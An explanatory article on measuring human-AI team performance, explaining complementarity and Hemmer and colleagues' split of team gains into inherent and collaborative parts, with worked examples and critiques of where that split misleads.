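# Inherent and collaboration-produced gains in human-AI teams

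## Why a team's score does not show where its gain came from

In a human-AI team, a person and an AI system work on the same task and give one joint answer. Examples include a radiologist who reads scans alongside an image classifier and a fact-checker who sees a language model's estimate before ruling on a claim. Researchers mostly study whether the two do better together than either would alone, which they call complementarity. Such a gain can have two sources. Part of it may be inherent, already present in the separate answers because the person is right on some cases where the AI is wrong, and vice versa. Part may be collaborative, arising only because the two exchanged something and reached a correct answer that neither had given. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) is the source of both terms and uses a hypothetical cancer diagnosis to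 illustrate a collaborative gain.

A radiologist wrongly concludes that a patient's tumour is malignant, and an AI that has analysed the patient's data wrongly returns "no cancer". Then either the radiologist learns which regions of the X-ray drove the AI's output, or the AI receives the patient's history, which only the radiologist had. Together they correctly diagnose the tumour as benign.

Now change one detail. The radiologist still answers "malignant", but the AI's answer is "benign", and the radiologist defers to it. The team is right again, and on a score sheet the two patients look identical. Yet in the altered case the right diagnosis existed before anyone compared notes, and a clerk with a good rule for whom to believe could have picked it out. In the original case there was nothing to pick. (The original also needs at least three possible diagnoses. On a yes-or-no question, a person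 and an AI that disagree cannot both be wrong.)

### What it means to beat both members

Each patient here is an instance, one question or case with a correct answer that somebody can establish or approximate, at least afterwards. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so they used the pooled judgement of five experienced specialists as their standard.

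An independent answer is the one the person or the AI gives before seeing anything from the other. Its loss is 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, or the size of the error when the answer is a number. The better member is whichever of the two has the lower average loss over the whole task, so the other member can still do better on some instances. Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with 25 instances, on which the AI errs 13 times and the person 15 times. The AI is the better member, but on 8 of the instances the person is right and the AI is wrong.

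A team reaches complementary team performance when its average loss is lower than the person's alone and also lower than the AI's alone. The idea goes back to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which criticized a run of studies on AI explanations. Those studies correctly reported that explanations helped people decide better. In one of them, people who had to spot deceptive reviews got 51.1% right alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 87.0%. In another, people who estimated house prices were off by an average of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with assistance, while the model alone was off by $200,000. In both cases, using the AI without the person would have been more accurate. Bansal and colleagues then ran their own experiments on tasks where they had matched the AI's accuracy to people's, and every combination of human and AI outperformed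 both the person alone and the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish human augmentation, where the team beats the unaided person, from human-AI synergy, where it beats both the person and the AI. Synergy is the same as complementary team performance. They describe an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AIs on different tasks. With fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, the people 55% and the team 69%, which is augmentation without synergy. With bird photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but the people scored 81% and the team 90%, which is both augmentation and synergy. Augmentation is far more common than synergy, and remained so when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled newer experiments with generative AI.

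Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, call an outcome complementarity if the team is most accurate, impairment if the unaided person is, and automation if the AI alone is. One of their cases shows that augmentation can be large without synergy. In data from 643 people answering multiple-choice questions, AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but GPT-4o alone still did better than the people who used it.

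So complementary team performance is the stricter test, and the right one for anyone choosing between a person, an AI and a team, but it provides little information. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that it gives only a yes or no, after the fact, and ignores the size of the gain and the effort behind it. An unskilled person and a bad AI can pass by doing slightly better together than either does alone, while no team can pass if its AI is already perfect.

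The test also doesn't show how the team reached its score. In the bird example, if the people and the AI made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on about 5 photographs in 100 (19% of 27%), and someone who always chose the right answer when either had it could reach about 95%. The team's 90% could therefore come entirely from choosing between existing answers, but it could also include some correct answers that neither the people nor the AI would have given alone.

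### Selection, averaging and interaction

The simplest way to get one answer from two is selection, in which the team uses one of the independent answers unchanged. Suppose a hospital has 100 scans, half of children and half of adults. The radiologist gets 45 of the children's scans and 30 of the adults' right, for a total of 75. The AI gets 35 and 45 right, for a total of 80. If the hospital sends the children's scans to the radiologist and the adults' to the AI, it gets 90 right, ten more than the AI alone, without any communication between the two. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) gives the general argument. A person who decides category by category whether to delegate could delegate everything and match the AI, or delegate nothing and match their own score. Choosing the better party in each category therefore cannot do worse than either member alone.

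With finer categories, a selection rule can choose more precisely between the two parties' answers. No selection rule can exceed best-of-both accuracy, which is the share of instances on which at least one independent answer is right. In the example with 25 instances, this limit is 20 out of 25, because both parties are wrong on the other 5.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared lay participants with GPT-5-mini on 952 test questions, ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The majority answer of a few participants was right on 49.9% of the questions, and the model was right on 68.9%. On 8.9% of the questions the people were right and the model was wrong, so always choosing the right answer when either side had it would give a best-of-both accuracy of 77.8%. The best rule the study found for choosing between the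 two answers, based on how confident each side was, reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone out of a possible 8.9.

Averaging combines the two independent answers by a fixed rule, again without any exchange between the person and the AI. Suppose a house is worth $300,000. The person estimates $340,000, which is off by $40,000, and the AI estimates $280,000, which is off by $20,000. The midpoint is $310,000, which is off by $10,000, while selecting either estimate would have left an error of at least $20,000. If the AI had estimated $320,000 instead, the midpoint would have been $330,000, which is worse than the AI's own estimate. An average can beat both estimates only when one is too high and the other too low.

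Averaging also works on diagnoses if each party gives probabilities. Suppose the radiologist assigns 50% to malignant, 45% to benign and 5% to no cancer, and the AI assigns 5%, 45% and 50%. Their top answers are the two wrong ones from the opening example. The averages are 27.5%, 45% and 27.5%, so the combined answer is benign, the same answer that Hemmer and colleagues' pair reached by talking. A new correct answer, meaning a correct team answer where both independent answers were wrong, therefore does not prove that the two parties talked.

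*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) combines selection and averaging in one formula. The team's answer on an instance is w times the person's answer plus (1 − w) times the AI's, with w between 0 and 1. If w is always 0 or 1, one party decides each instance, and the gain is across instances. If w lies in between, both parties contribute to each instance, and the gain is within instances. The paper measures across-instance gain by the variance of w, and within-instance gain by 1 minus the average squared difference between the two parties' weights. If the person's weights on four instances are 0, 0, 1 and 1, the across-instance measure is 0.25 and the within-instance measure is 0. If the person's weight is always 0.3, the measures are 0 and 0.84. The formula cannot express a team answer outside the range between the person's answer and the AI's.

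Interaction is an exchange after which at least one party can change its answer or form a new one. It can produce an answer that no weighted average of the original estimates would give. Suppose the person now values the $300,000 house at $340,000 and the AI values it at $330,000. The person has noticed damp in the cellar but overestimated the floor area. The AI has the correct floor area but no data on the damp. After they discuss their reasons, the person corrects the area, keeps the deduction for damp and settles on $305,000. A weighted average of their original estimates could not have been lower than $330,000.

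An exchange often produces no new answer. A radiologist may hear the AI's reasons and then simply adopt its diagnosis. They have interacted, but the team's answer is one of the two that already existed, so in the data it looks exactly like selection. Ferrario and colleagues use "reliance" for cases where the team's output must equal one of the two independent answers, and contrast it with exchanges that allow an averaged or entirely new answer. To trace a gain to its source, it is better to separate averaging from new answers, because averaging needs no exchange.

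### Equal scores by different routes

Hemmer and colleagues extend their 25-instance example with a hypothetical team that makes 9 errors, compared with 13 for the AI alone. The team adopts the person's correct answer on 3 instances and finds a new correct answer on 3 more, but gets 2 wrong that the AI had right. Another team that only chose between the person's answer and the AI's would also make 9 errors if it sided with the person on 4 of the 8 instances where only the person is right, and with the AI everywhere else.

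| Independent answers | Instances | Right, team that interacts | Right, team that only selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Only the person right | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Neither right | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 16 | 16 |

Both teams score 64% and reach complementary team performance. One team solved three cases that neither member could solve alone, but got two wrong that it should have got right. The other team had no cases of either kind.

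Such near ties occur in real data. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had 1,501 people judge whether statements were true or false while seeing GPT-4o's probability for each one. The participants got 73.5% right, and the AI alone would have got 73.3%. They did worse than the AI where it was confident and better where it was unsure, so they had not just copied it. When its probability was 50%, no better than a coin toss, they were right 62% of the time.

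The three economists used those results to design two policies. In both, the AI judges the statements on which it is confident, and people judge the uncertain ones. People see the AI's probability for each statement under the first policy but not under the second. The predicted accuracies were 75.1% and 74.8%, respectively, and when the economists tested both policies with new participants, the difference in results was not statistically significant.

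The better policy was predicted to beat the AI alone by 1.8 points, and 1.5 of those points were available just by deciding who should answer, without showing anyone the AI's estimates. A newsroom with the same task could therefore skip the assistance, along with its interface and training, and lose only about 0.3 points. In general, anyone who can tell in advance which party to trust can get the gain from selection by routing cases, without any conversation between the human and the AI.

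Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar view of real diagnosis in their radiology experiment. They calculate that most patients are best left to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. This is because the radiologists gave the prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. If they had combined the two correctly, it would have been best to leave many more patients to the assisted radiologist. The result is evidence against the assistance those radiologists got, but much weaker evidence against the kind of exchange in Hemmer and colleagues' example, where each side learns the other's reasons.

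Routing cannot produce a correct answer when both parties are wrong. On Xu and colleagues' questions, a perfect router would score 77.8%, so any team that scored higher must have produced correct answers that neither side gave. A team that scores below its ceiling may also have produced such answers. The interacting team in the table scores 16, below its best-of-both ceiling of 20, yet three of its correct answers are new.

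Routing a question to whoever is likely to be right requires some sign of who that is before the correct answer is known, and such signs can fail. On the deception questions in Xu and colleagues' set, the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. In such cases, hearing the other side's reasons may be the only way to find out whose answer to take, so a conversation can be worthwhile even if it never produces anything new.

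To tell these possibilities apart, the experimenter needs the human's independent answer, the AI's independent answer, the team's answer and the correct answer for every instance, not just the overall scores of the team and its members. The experimenter has to collect the independent answers before either party receives anything from the other.

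## How a gain is divided into an inherent and a collaborative part

With those four answers for every instance, an experimenter can calculate how much of a team's gain came from each source. Hemmer, Schemmer, Kühl, Vössing and Satzger published the method in the *European Journal of Information Systems*. They distinguish what a team could gain, the complementarity potential, from what it does gain, the complementarity effect. The potential depends only on the independent answers, so an experimenter can calculate it before the human and the AI work together. Both the potential and the effect have an inherent and a collaborative part. Earlier theory, including *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, had described different kinds of complementarity without separating the potential from the effect.

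### What a team could gain

A team can match its better member by always using that member's answer, so only improvements on the better member count as gains. Perfect answers would have no loss, so the largest possible gain equals the better member's loss.

For a single instance, let b be the loss of the better member and o the loss of the other member. The averages over the whole task determine who is better, so b refers to the same party throughout, even on instances where that party did worse. (If the averages are equal, the formulas treat the AI as the better member.) The potentials are:

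- total potential = average of b
- inherent potential = average of max(0, b − o)
- collaborative potential = average of min(b, o)

The term max(0, b − o) is the saving from switching to the other member's answer, and it is zero where switching would not help. The term min(b, o) is the smaller of the two losses, which remains even if the team always uses the better answer.

In the example with 25 instances, the AI is the better member, with 13 errors against the person's 15. Each error is a loss of 1, and the instances fall into four groups:

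| Independent answers | Instances | Inherent potential | Collaborative potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the person right | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Neither right | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 8 | 5 |

The total potential is 13, of which 8 is inherent and 5 collaborative. Hemmer and colleagues count errors here instead of averaging them; dividing by 25 gives averages of 0.52, 0.32 and 0.20. The ten instances that only the AI got right add no potential, because the AI's score already includes them. If the person had been the starting point, these ten would have been the inherent potential, the collaborative potential would still have been 5, and the total would have been 15.

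The two parts always add up to the total. On an instance where the other member did better, the inherent part is b − o and the collaborative part is o. On an instance where the other member did no better, the inherent part is 0 and the collaborative part is b. The sum is b in both cases, so the averages of the two parts add up to the average of b.

The same holds when the loss is the size of an error. Suppose an AI is more accurate overall than its human teammate at valuing houses. On one house, the AI is off by $40,000 and the person by $10,000, so $30,000 of the AI's error is inherent potential and $10,000 is collaborative potential. On another, the AI is off by $20,000 and the person by $80,000. Using the person's estimate would not reduce the error there, so all $20,000 is collaborative potential.

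The division depends on how many errors the two members share, which their scores alone don't show. An AI with 13 errors and a person with 15 on the same 25 instances must share at least 3 errors and could share as many as 13. The inherent potential could therefore be anything from 10 down to 0, while the total potential is 13 in every case. If the errors were independent, the two would share about 8 and the inherent potential would be about 5. The pair in the example has an inherent potential of 8 because its errors overlap less than chance would predict.

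For a given score of the better member, a larger inherent potential therefore means a smaller collaborative one. In an image recognition experiment, Hemmer and colleagues compared two AIs that had the same error rate but made different mistakes. Inherent potential made up 24% of the total potential with one AI and 93% with the other.

At the opposite extreme, the inherent potential is zero if the better member does at least as well as the other on every instance. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites earlier research warning that putting a person and a model together is no reason to expect complementarity, and that one should be able to name a concrete source for it, such as different information or different objectives. The formula makes that advice quantitative. A team with no inherent potential can still improve on its better member,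 but only by finding answers better than both members' independent ones.

When answers are either right or wrong, the inherent potential is the best-of-both accuracy minus the better member's accuracy, and the collaborative potential is 100% minus the best-of-both accuracy. On Xu and colleagues' test questions, the inherent potential is 8.9 percentage points and the collaborative potential is 22.2.

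The 22.2 points are the share of questions that both sides got wrong, including any that discussion would not solve, so they do not measure what collaboration could deliver.

The verbal description of the collaborative part has also changed over time. Schemmer (2023), in *From Competition to Complementarity*, a dissertation with an early version of the framework, described it as a new type of knowledge that emerges only through interaction. The first preprint by Hemmer and colleagues also allowed it to come from simply averaging an estimate that is too high with one that is too low. The published article says that only interaction can realise this potential. But the formula is the same in both versions and uses only losses, so it would count the gain from such averaging as collaborative even if the human and the AI had never interacted.

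### What the team did gain

Let t be the team's loss on an instance. The total effect is the average of b − t, the amount by which the team improves on its better member. It is positive exactly when the team reaches complementary team performance. In the 25-instance example, the team makes 9 errors and the AI alone makes 13, so the effect is 4 errors, or 31% of the potential of 13.

The division depends on how the team's loss on an instance compares with b, the better member's loss, and o, the other member's loss. If o is lower than b, any part of the team's reduction in loss that lies between b and o is inherent, because the team could have achieved it by using the other member's answer. Any reduction below both b and o, toward a loss of zero, is collaborative. If the team's loss is above b, the whole difference counts against the collaborative effect.

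Hemmer and colleagues write this out as a list of cases, which is equivalent to two shorter formulas:

- inherent effect = average of max(0, b − max(o, t))
- collaborative effect = average of [max(0, min(b, o) − t) − max(0, t − b)]

They illustrate the cases with four scenarios for a single instance, assuming that the AI is the better member overall. The table below applies these scenarios to invented house valuations, with errors in thousands of dollars. It adds a fifth house for a situation that the formulas cover but the four scenarios omit.

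| What happens | AI's error | Person's error | Team's error | Inherent effect | Collaborative effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent gain partly realised | 40 | 10 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Inherent gain fully realised and exceeded | 40 | 10 | 4 | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Inherent gain not realised | 40 | 10 | 55 | 0 | −15 | −15 |
| AI ahead, team improves on it | 20 | 80 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
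| AI ahead, team does worse | 20 | 80 | 30 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Average | 32 | 38 | 23.8 | 9 | −0.8 | 8.2 |

On the first house, the person's estimate is $30,000 closer than the AI's. The team settles on an estimate between the two, which is $15,000 closer than the AI's. If the team had adopted the person's estimate, the inherent effect would have been the full $30,000 and the collaborative effect would still have been zero.

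On the second house, the team's estimate is better than both the person's and the AI's. The $30,000 of the gain that the team could have got by using the person's estimate is inherent, and the remaining $6,000 is collaborative.

The third house has the same inherent potential, but the team realises none of it, because its estimate is further from the truth than either member's. Its error is $15,000 larger than the AI's, and the formulas count this difference as a negative collaborative effect. If the team had kept the AI's estimate, both effects would have been zero.

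On the last two houses, the AI is more accurate than the person, so there is no inherent gain. Any improvement the team makes on the AI's estimate is entirely collaborative, and so is any loss of accuracy when the person pulls the team away from the AI's better estimate.

The two effects add up to the total for much the same reason as the two potentials do. When the team beats the better member, the saving of b − t either lies entirely on one side of the other member's loss, o, or is split in two at o. When the team does worse than the better member, the inherent effect is zero and the collaborative effect is all of b − t.

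When each answer is either right or wrong, both effects can be calculated by counting instances. The inherent effect is the number of instances that the weaker member and the team got right but the better member got wrong. The collaborative effect is the number that the team got right but neither member did, minus the number that the better member got right but the team got wrong.

In the 25-instance example, the inherent effect is 3 because the team took over three correct answers from the person. The collaborative effect is 3 − 2 = 1 because the team produced three new correct answers but lost two that the AI had right when working alone. Those two count as losses whether or not the person was also right.

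The formulas treat missed opportunities and damage differently. On the other 5 instances where only the person was right, the team stays wrong, as the AI alone would have been. These instances count only as unrealised potential, giving an inherent effect of 3 out of a possible 8. The two lost answers, however, lower the team's performance relative to the AI's. The inherent effect can therefore never be negative, while the collaborative effect can be, and with numerical errors it has no lower limit.

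Here is how the division works for three teams that all get 16 of the 25 instances right:

- The team in Hemmer and colleagues' example has an inherent effect of 3 and a collaborative effect of 1.
- The team that only selects, and takes the person's side on 4 of the 8 instances where only the person is right, has effects of 4 and 0.
- A team in which the person overrules the AI on all 8 of those instances, but also on 4 where only the AI is right, has effects of 8 and −4.

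These teams would need different improvements. The last team already uses everything the person knows, and would reach 20 right answers if the person stopped overruling the AI when it was right. The selecting team never overrules the AI wrongly, but it misses half of the cases where it should. For the team in the original example, it would make sense to find out how the exchange produced three new correct answers, and whether it could do so without losing the other two.

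Choosing between the two members' independent answers can never produce a positive collaborative effect, because the chosen answer cannot be better than both. A positive effect therefore means that the team did better than both members on at least some instances. The team may also have done so when the overall effect is negative, because the better answers it failed to use may outnumber the new ones it produced. In both of Hemmer and colleagues' experiments, on house prices and on images, the collaborative effect was negative overall but positive for some individual houses and images.

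### Assumptions behind the formulas

The calculation only works if the person and the AI can each answer every instance alone. An AI that marks suspicious regions on a scan but gives no diagnosis has no loss to compare with the radiologist's. Hemmer and colleagues limit the framework to one person and one AI making decisions, and leave larger teams and creative or generative work to future research.

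Somebody must also be able to establish the correct answer, though possibly long after the decision. The formulas measure potential against a perfect score, so when chance affects the outcome, as it does with house prices, the collaborative potential includes some error that nobody could have avoided.

Hemmer and colleagues suggest that other applications could use measures such as recall and precision for the loss, but of these two, only recall fits the formulas directly. Recall is the share of actual cancers that a radiologist finds. It is an average over a fixed set of patients, and a missed cancer can count as a loss of 1. Precision is the share of cancer diagnoses that turn out to be right. The person, the AI and the team will each diagnose cancer in a different set of patients, so there is no common set to average over.

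The last assumption is that the experimenter has a record of both independent answers. Hemmer and colleagues had each participant answer first, then showed them the AI's answer and asked for a final decision, which counted as the team's. This gives a complete record for every person and every instance, but it may also change what people do. Hemmer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their first preprint, noting that people who see the AI's recommendation at the outset may put less thought into the task because they already have a possible answer. The effects they measured might therefore differ in a workplace where the AI's answer appears straight away.

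For some tasks, answering first is not possible at all. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 people play a game in which they managed the stock of a shop. Each order affects how much stock is left for the next decision, so after the first few orders a person working alone and the same person working with an AI would no longer be facing the same situation. The participants therefore played each product only once, either with a language model's advice or without it. (Those without it still saw the recommendation of a conventional ordering formula.)

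Baek and colleagues could still calculate the total effect from group averages. People who had the language model's advice scored 0.534 on a normalised scale of profit, about 10% above the better of two baselines, unassisted people and the AI alone. But they could not divide this effect into an inherent and a collaborative part, because nobody knows what an assisted player would have ordered without the advice.

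They also show that the total effect can be positive even when nobody gains from collaborating with the AI. Suppose one person would score 40 alone, another would score 60, and the AI scores 50. The people average 50, the same as the AI. When both get access to the AI, the weaker person copies it and scores 50, while the stronger one ignores it and scores 60. The average rises to 55, which is better than the people or the AI alone, but each person has only matched the better of their own score and the AI's.

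To find out whether this explained their result, Baek and colleagues used the spread of scores in the two groups to calculate the minimum share of people who gained. Suppose 80% of people could score no more than 50 points using the better of their own play and the AI's, but only 30% of people with advice score that low. Then 70% beat 50 points when only 20% could have done so without collaborating, so at least 50% must have beaten it only because they worked with the AI. For the three products in the game, the minimum shares were 60%, 30% and 36%.

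These rough figures suggest that copying and ignoring do not fully explain the results. Each group had only about 23 people per product, so a gap of well over 10 percentage points could easily arise by chance. The average gain per person, measured against the better of that person's own play and the AI's, was clearly positive for only one of the three products.

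## Cases in which the division misleads

The inherent and collaborative effects always add up to the team's total gain, but their names can mislead readers about whether the gain came from answers that already existed or from working together. The four kinds of case below illustrate this. The calculations apply Hemmer and colleagues' definitions to made-up teams and do not appear in their article.

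### Bad choices count as collaboration

When a person and a better-performing AI disagree and the team wrongly chooses the person's answer, the formulas count the loss as collaborative, even though the team only selected between two existing answers. The inherent effect includes only correct selections, so it can't be used to measure how well a team chooses.

In the 25-instance example, a team that settles every disagreement by tossing a coin realises half of the inherent potential on average, even though it can't tell who is right. On the 8 instances where only the person is right, it picks the person's answer 4 times on average, for an inherent effect of +4. On the 10 where only the AI is right, it rejects the AI's answer 5 times on average, for a collaborative effect of −5. The total is −1, because the team makes 14 errors and the AI alone makes 13. A team that always followed the person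 would realise all of the inherent potential and still do worse, with effects of +8 and −10.

The share of the inherent potential that a team realises therefore means little without the rate at which the team keeps the AI's answer when only the AI is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, 10 of which took an approach that uses both rates. The rates are 50% and 50% for the coin-tossing team, and 100% and 0% for the team that always follows the person. They add up to about 100% for any team that chooses without regard to who is right, however much it favours one side, so only a sum above 100% is a sign of skill. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between how often people follow an AI and how well they can tell its good advice from its bad.

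In Hemmer and colleagues' image experiment, teams working with the AI whose mistakes overlapped least with people's had an inherent effect of 22.0 percentage points, which was 89% of the potential. People who ignored the AI completely would have reached 100%, so the 89% alone isn't enough to establish Hemmer and colleagues' interpretation that people tended to rely on the AI when it was right and on themselves when it was wrong.

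The other published averages do support their reading, however. The AI alone was right in 27.7% of cases, both sides were wrong in 1.9%, and the collaborative effect was −9.9 points. Even if the teams solved every case that both sides had got wrong, they lost at most 11.8 points of the AI's correct answers, which is 43% of 27.7. They were therefore right at least 57% of the time when only the AI had been right. When only the person had been right, the teams were right 89% of the time. The two rates sum to at least 146%, far above the 100% expected from choosing between the two answers by coin toss.

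The collaborative effect in this experiment had little to do with new correct answers, because there were hardly any cases where the human and the AI were both wrong on their own. With the other AI, the effect was much closer to zero, at −1.8 points. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the difference to people sometimes relying on wrong AI answers or failing to rely on right ones. Only the second reason fits their formula, because a team that follows a wrong AI does exactly as badly as the AI alone, which counts as zero. The effect can fall only if the team loses more of the AI's correct answers or finds fewer new ones, and the change of AI made both more likely. The share of cases where only the AI was right rose from 9.7% with the other AI to 27.7% with this one, while the share where both were wrong fell from 20.3% to 1.9%.

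### Two accounts of the same gain

In an example from Hemmer and colleagues, the interacting team adopted three correct answers from the person, found three new ones and lost two, so its inherent effect is 3 and its collaborative effect is 1. How well these numbers describe the team depends on how it lost the two answers.

If the person was wrong on both instances and the team sided with the person, the two losses are wrong selections and should be subtracted from the three correct answers taken from the person. Selection then contributed 3 − 2 = 1 and new correct answers contributed 3, the reverse of the published figures. If the person and the AI were instead both right but abandoned the correct answer during their exchange, selection contributed 3, while the exchange produced three correct answers and lost two, for a net 1. The published figures are then a fair description.

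The two accounts imply different remedies. A manager who sees 3 and 1 might conclude that most of the benefit comes from choosing between existing answers, and replace the discussions with a rule for whom to believe. A manager who sees 1 and 3 should keep the discussions and help the team choose between answers.

Reporting the results separately for each combination of independent answers avoids the problem. The table does this for both versions of the team and for the coin-tossing team:

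| Independent answers | Instances | Right, if the team lost 2 by wrong selection | Right, if the team lost 2 by overturning agreement | Right, coin-tossing team (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Only the AI right | 10 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Only the person right | 8 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Neither right | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

The first two teams have the same inherent effect, collaborative effect and total, but the first two rows show how they differ. When a team gets an instance wrong that only the AI got right, it is still unclear whether the team adopted the person's wrong answer or came up with a different one. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter has to record everyone's answers, not just whether they were right. With numerical answers, the equivalent is to report three amounts: the gains that the other member's estimate would also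 have given, the gains beyond both estimates, and the losses relative to the better member.

This kind of reporting has a precedent in Raees and Papangelis, who list all eight combinations of a right or wrong person, AI and final decision, and compare how three schools of measurement label them. Under the oldest approach, which 10 of the 22 experiments used, every correct final decision counts as "appropriate reliance", even if both the person and the AI had been wrong. The approach with the two rates has no label for cases where both were right or both were wrong, so it leaves out new correct answers. Only the third approach, which 2 experiments used, has a separate name for each combination, such as "beneficial under-reliance" for a correct decision after two wrong answers. Yet 20 of the 22 experiments had people answer before they saw the AI's advice, so most researchers in this field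 already collect the data needed for a full table.

### Averages that nobody discussed

The formulas can count a gain as collaborative even when the person and the AI have had no contact. Suppose a house is worth $500,000. The person estimates $400,000, and the AI, which is more accurate over the whole task, estimates $620,000. A spreadsheet takes the midpoint, $510,000. The AI's error was $120,000, the person's was $100,000 and the midpoint's is $10,000, so the total gain over the AI is $110,000. The formulas count $20,000 of this as inherent, because using the person's estimate would have reduced the error by that much, and the remaining $90,000 as collaborative.

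On another house worth $500,000, the person estimates $490,000 and the AI $540,000. The midpoint is $515,000, and its error is $25,000 smaller than the AI's. This time the whole gain is inherent, because the person's estimate was closer than the midpoint. The spreadsheet took the midpoint for both houses, and the label depends only on whether that midpoint is closer to the true value than both estimates.

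Hemmer and colleagues say in a note that a team can't realise collaborative potential by relying on one of the individual decisions. That is true of selecting one decision, but it doesn't rule out realising that potential by averaging the decisions.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* works out how much a fixed average can achieve when the loss is the squared error. Let h be the person's estimate, a the AI's and y the truth. The best weight for the person's estimate, if it lies between 0 and 1, is

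w = − sum of (h − a)(a − y) / sum of (h − a)²

The numerator is positive if the person tends to depart from the AI's estimate in the direction that corrects its error. For the two houses above, w is about 0.56. If the person's departures don't tend to correct the error, the best weight is 0 and averaging gains nothing. The paper illustrates this with a model trained on Californian house prices and simulated human estimates. Averaging beat the better of the two estimates only when the human departures were corrective and large enough.

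This matters for the one piece of evidence that Hemmer and colleagues offer for collaborative gains on house prices. On 3 of the 15 houses, the teams were on average more accurate than both the people and the AI alone. They conclude that this result and a similar one for images prove that the collaborative component exists. But the AI in this experiment gave only a price and a range of uncertainty, which the participants then adjusted. People who simply moved part of the way from their own estimate towards the AI's could have produced the same result without learning anything new about the house. They interacted with the AI in that they saw its estimate and could change theirs, but a formula that combined the two estimates might have done as well. Comparing the teams' errors with those of the midpoint between the two estimates would help to settle this, and the experiment recorded the data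 needed to do so.

### Questions with only two answers

On a yes-or-no question, if the person and the AI are both wrong, they have given the same answer. The team can therefore reach a correct answer that neither gave only by rejecting the answer they agreed on.

A team can correctly reject an answer that the person and the AI both gave. For example, after both report a tumour, a radiologist may see that the AI's answer rests on a shadow that is really an old surgical scar, and realise that they misread it too. But such a reversal needs a strong reason. If the person and the AI are each right 80% of the time and err independently, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. Their shared answer is therefore right 94% of the time, and a team that overturned agreements at random would lose, on average, 16 correct answers for each one it gained.

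If a team never overturns an answer its members agree on, its collaborative effect on yes-or-no questions cannot be positive. The effect equals minus the number of times the team rejects the better member's correct answer. A negative figure in such an experiment shows that the team made some wrong selections, but not whether discussion helped.

Discussion can help a team a great deal without adding to the measured collaborative effect. When the person and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, the team's answer always matches one of theirs. If they discuss it and work out that the person is right, the gain counts as inherent. If they work out that the AI is right, and the AI is the better member, no gain is recorded, even if the discussion stopped the person from overruling the AI.

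The usual measures of reliance don't fill this gap. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which uses the two rates described above, notes that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first answer and the AI's advice agree. On yes-or-no questions, only those cases can yield a correct answer that neither the person nor the AI had already given.

The result is different if both sides give probabilities. Suppose the person puts the chance of "yes" at 70% and the AI puts it at 80%. Any average lies between the two, so the AI's 80% is better than the average if the truth is "yes", and the person's 70% is better if it is "no". *Tree-Based Formalization* proves that on yes-or-no questions, no rule that keeps the team's probability between the two originals can beat the better of them on any instance, provided that the loss never rises when someone assigns more probability to the truth. A rule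 that can go outside that range can beat both. For example, multiplying the person's odds of 7 to 3 by the AI's odds of 8 to 2 gives a probability of about 90%. If the truth is "no", this is worse than both originals. If the truth is "yes", it is better than both, and the formulas would again record a collaborative gain although nobody had interacted.

With more than two options, whether the team gains at all can depend on the choice of loss. In the earlier example with three possible diagnoses, averaging the probabilities made benign, the correct diagnosis, the most probable. If the loss counts wrong answers, the collaborative effect is 1, because the team gives a correct answer that neither the radiologist nor the AI gave. But the radiologist, the AI and the average all give benign a probability of 45%, so the team gains nothing if the loss depends only on the probability assigned to the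 correct diagnosis.

### Sorting by answers instead of losses

Ferrario and colleagues distinguish reliance, in which the team only selects between the human's answer and the AI's, from complementarity, in which the team may also give a different answer. This distinction depends on the team's answer rather than its loss.

This approach handles wrong selections better than the formulas do. A team that adopts the person's wrong answer has relied on the wrong party, so the loss should be counted with the other selections. In the 25-instance example, if the two lost answers were wrong selections, this gives the account with +1 from selection and +3 from new answers. The approach also treats the two midpoints alike, since neither matches an original estimate.

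Neither the team's answer nor its loss shows whether the human and the AI interacted. If the answer is the midpoint of their two estimates, a spreadsheet could have computed it, or they could have agreed on it after an hour of discussion. Ferrario and colleagues say that complementarity requires an exchange of information, whereas reliance involves none. But their formal test is complementary team performance, which a team can also reach by only selecting between the human's answers and the AI's.

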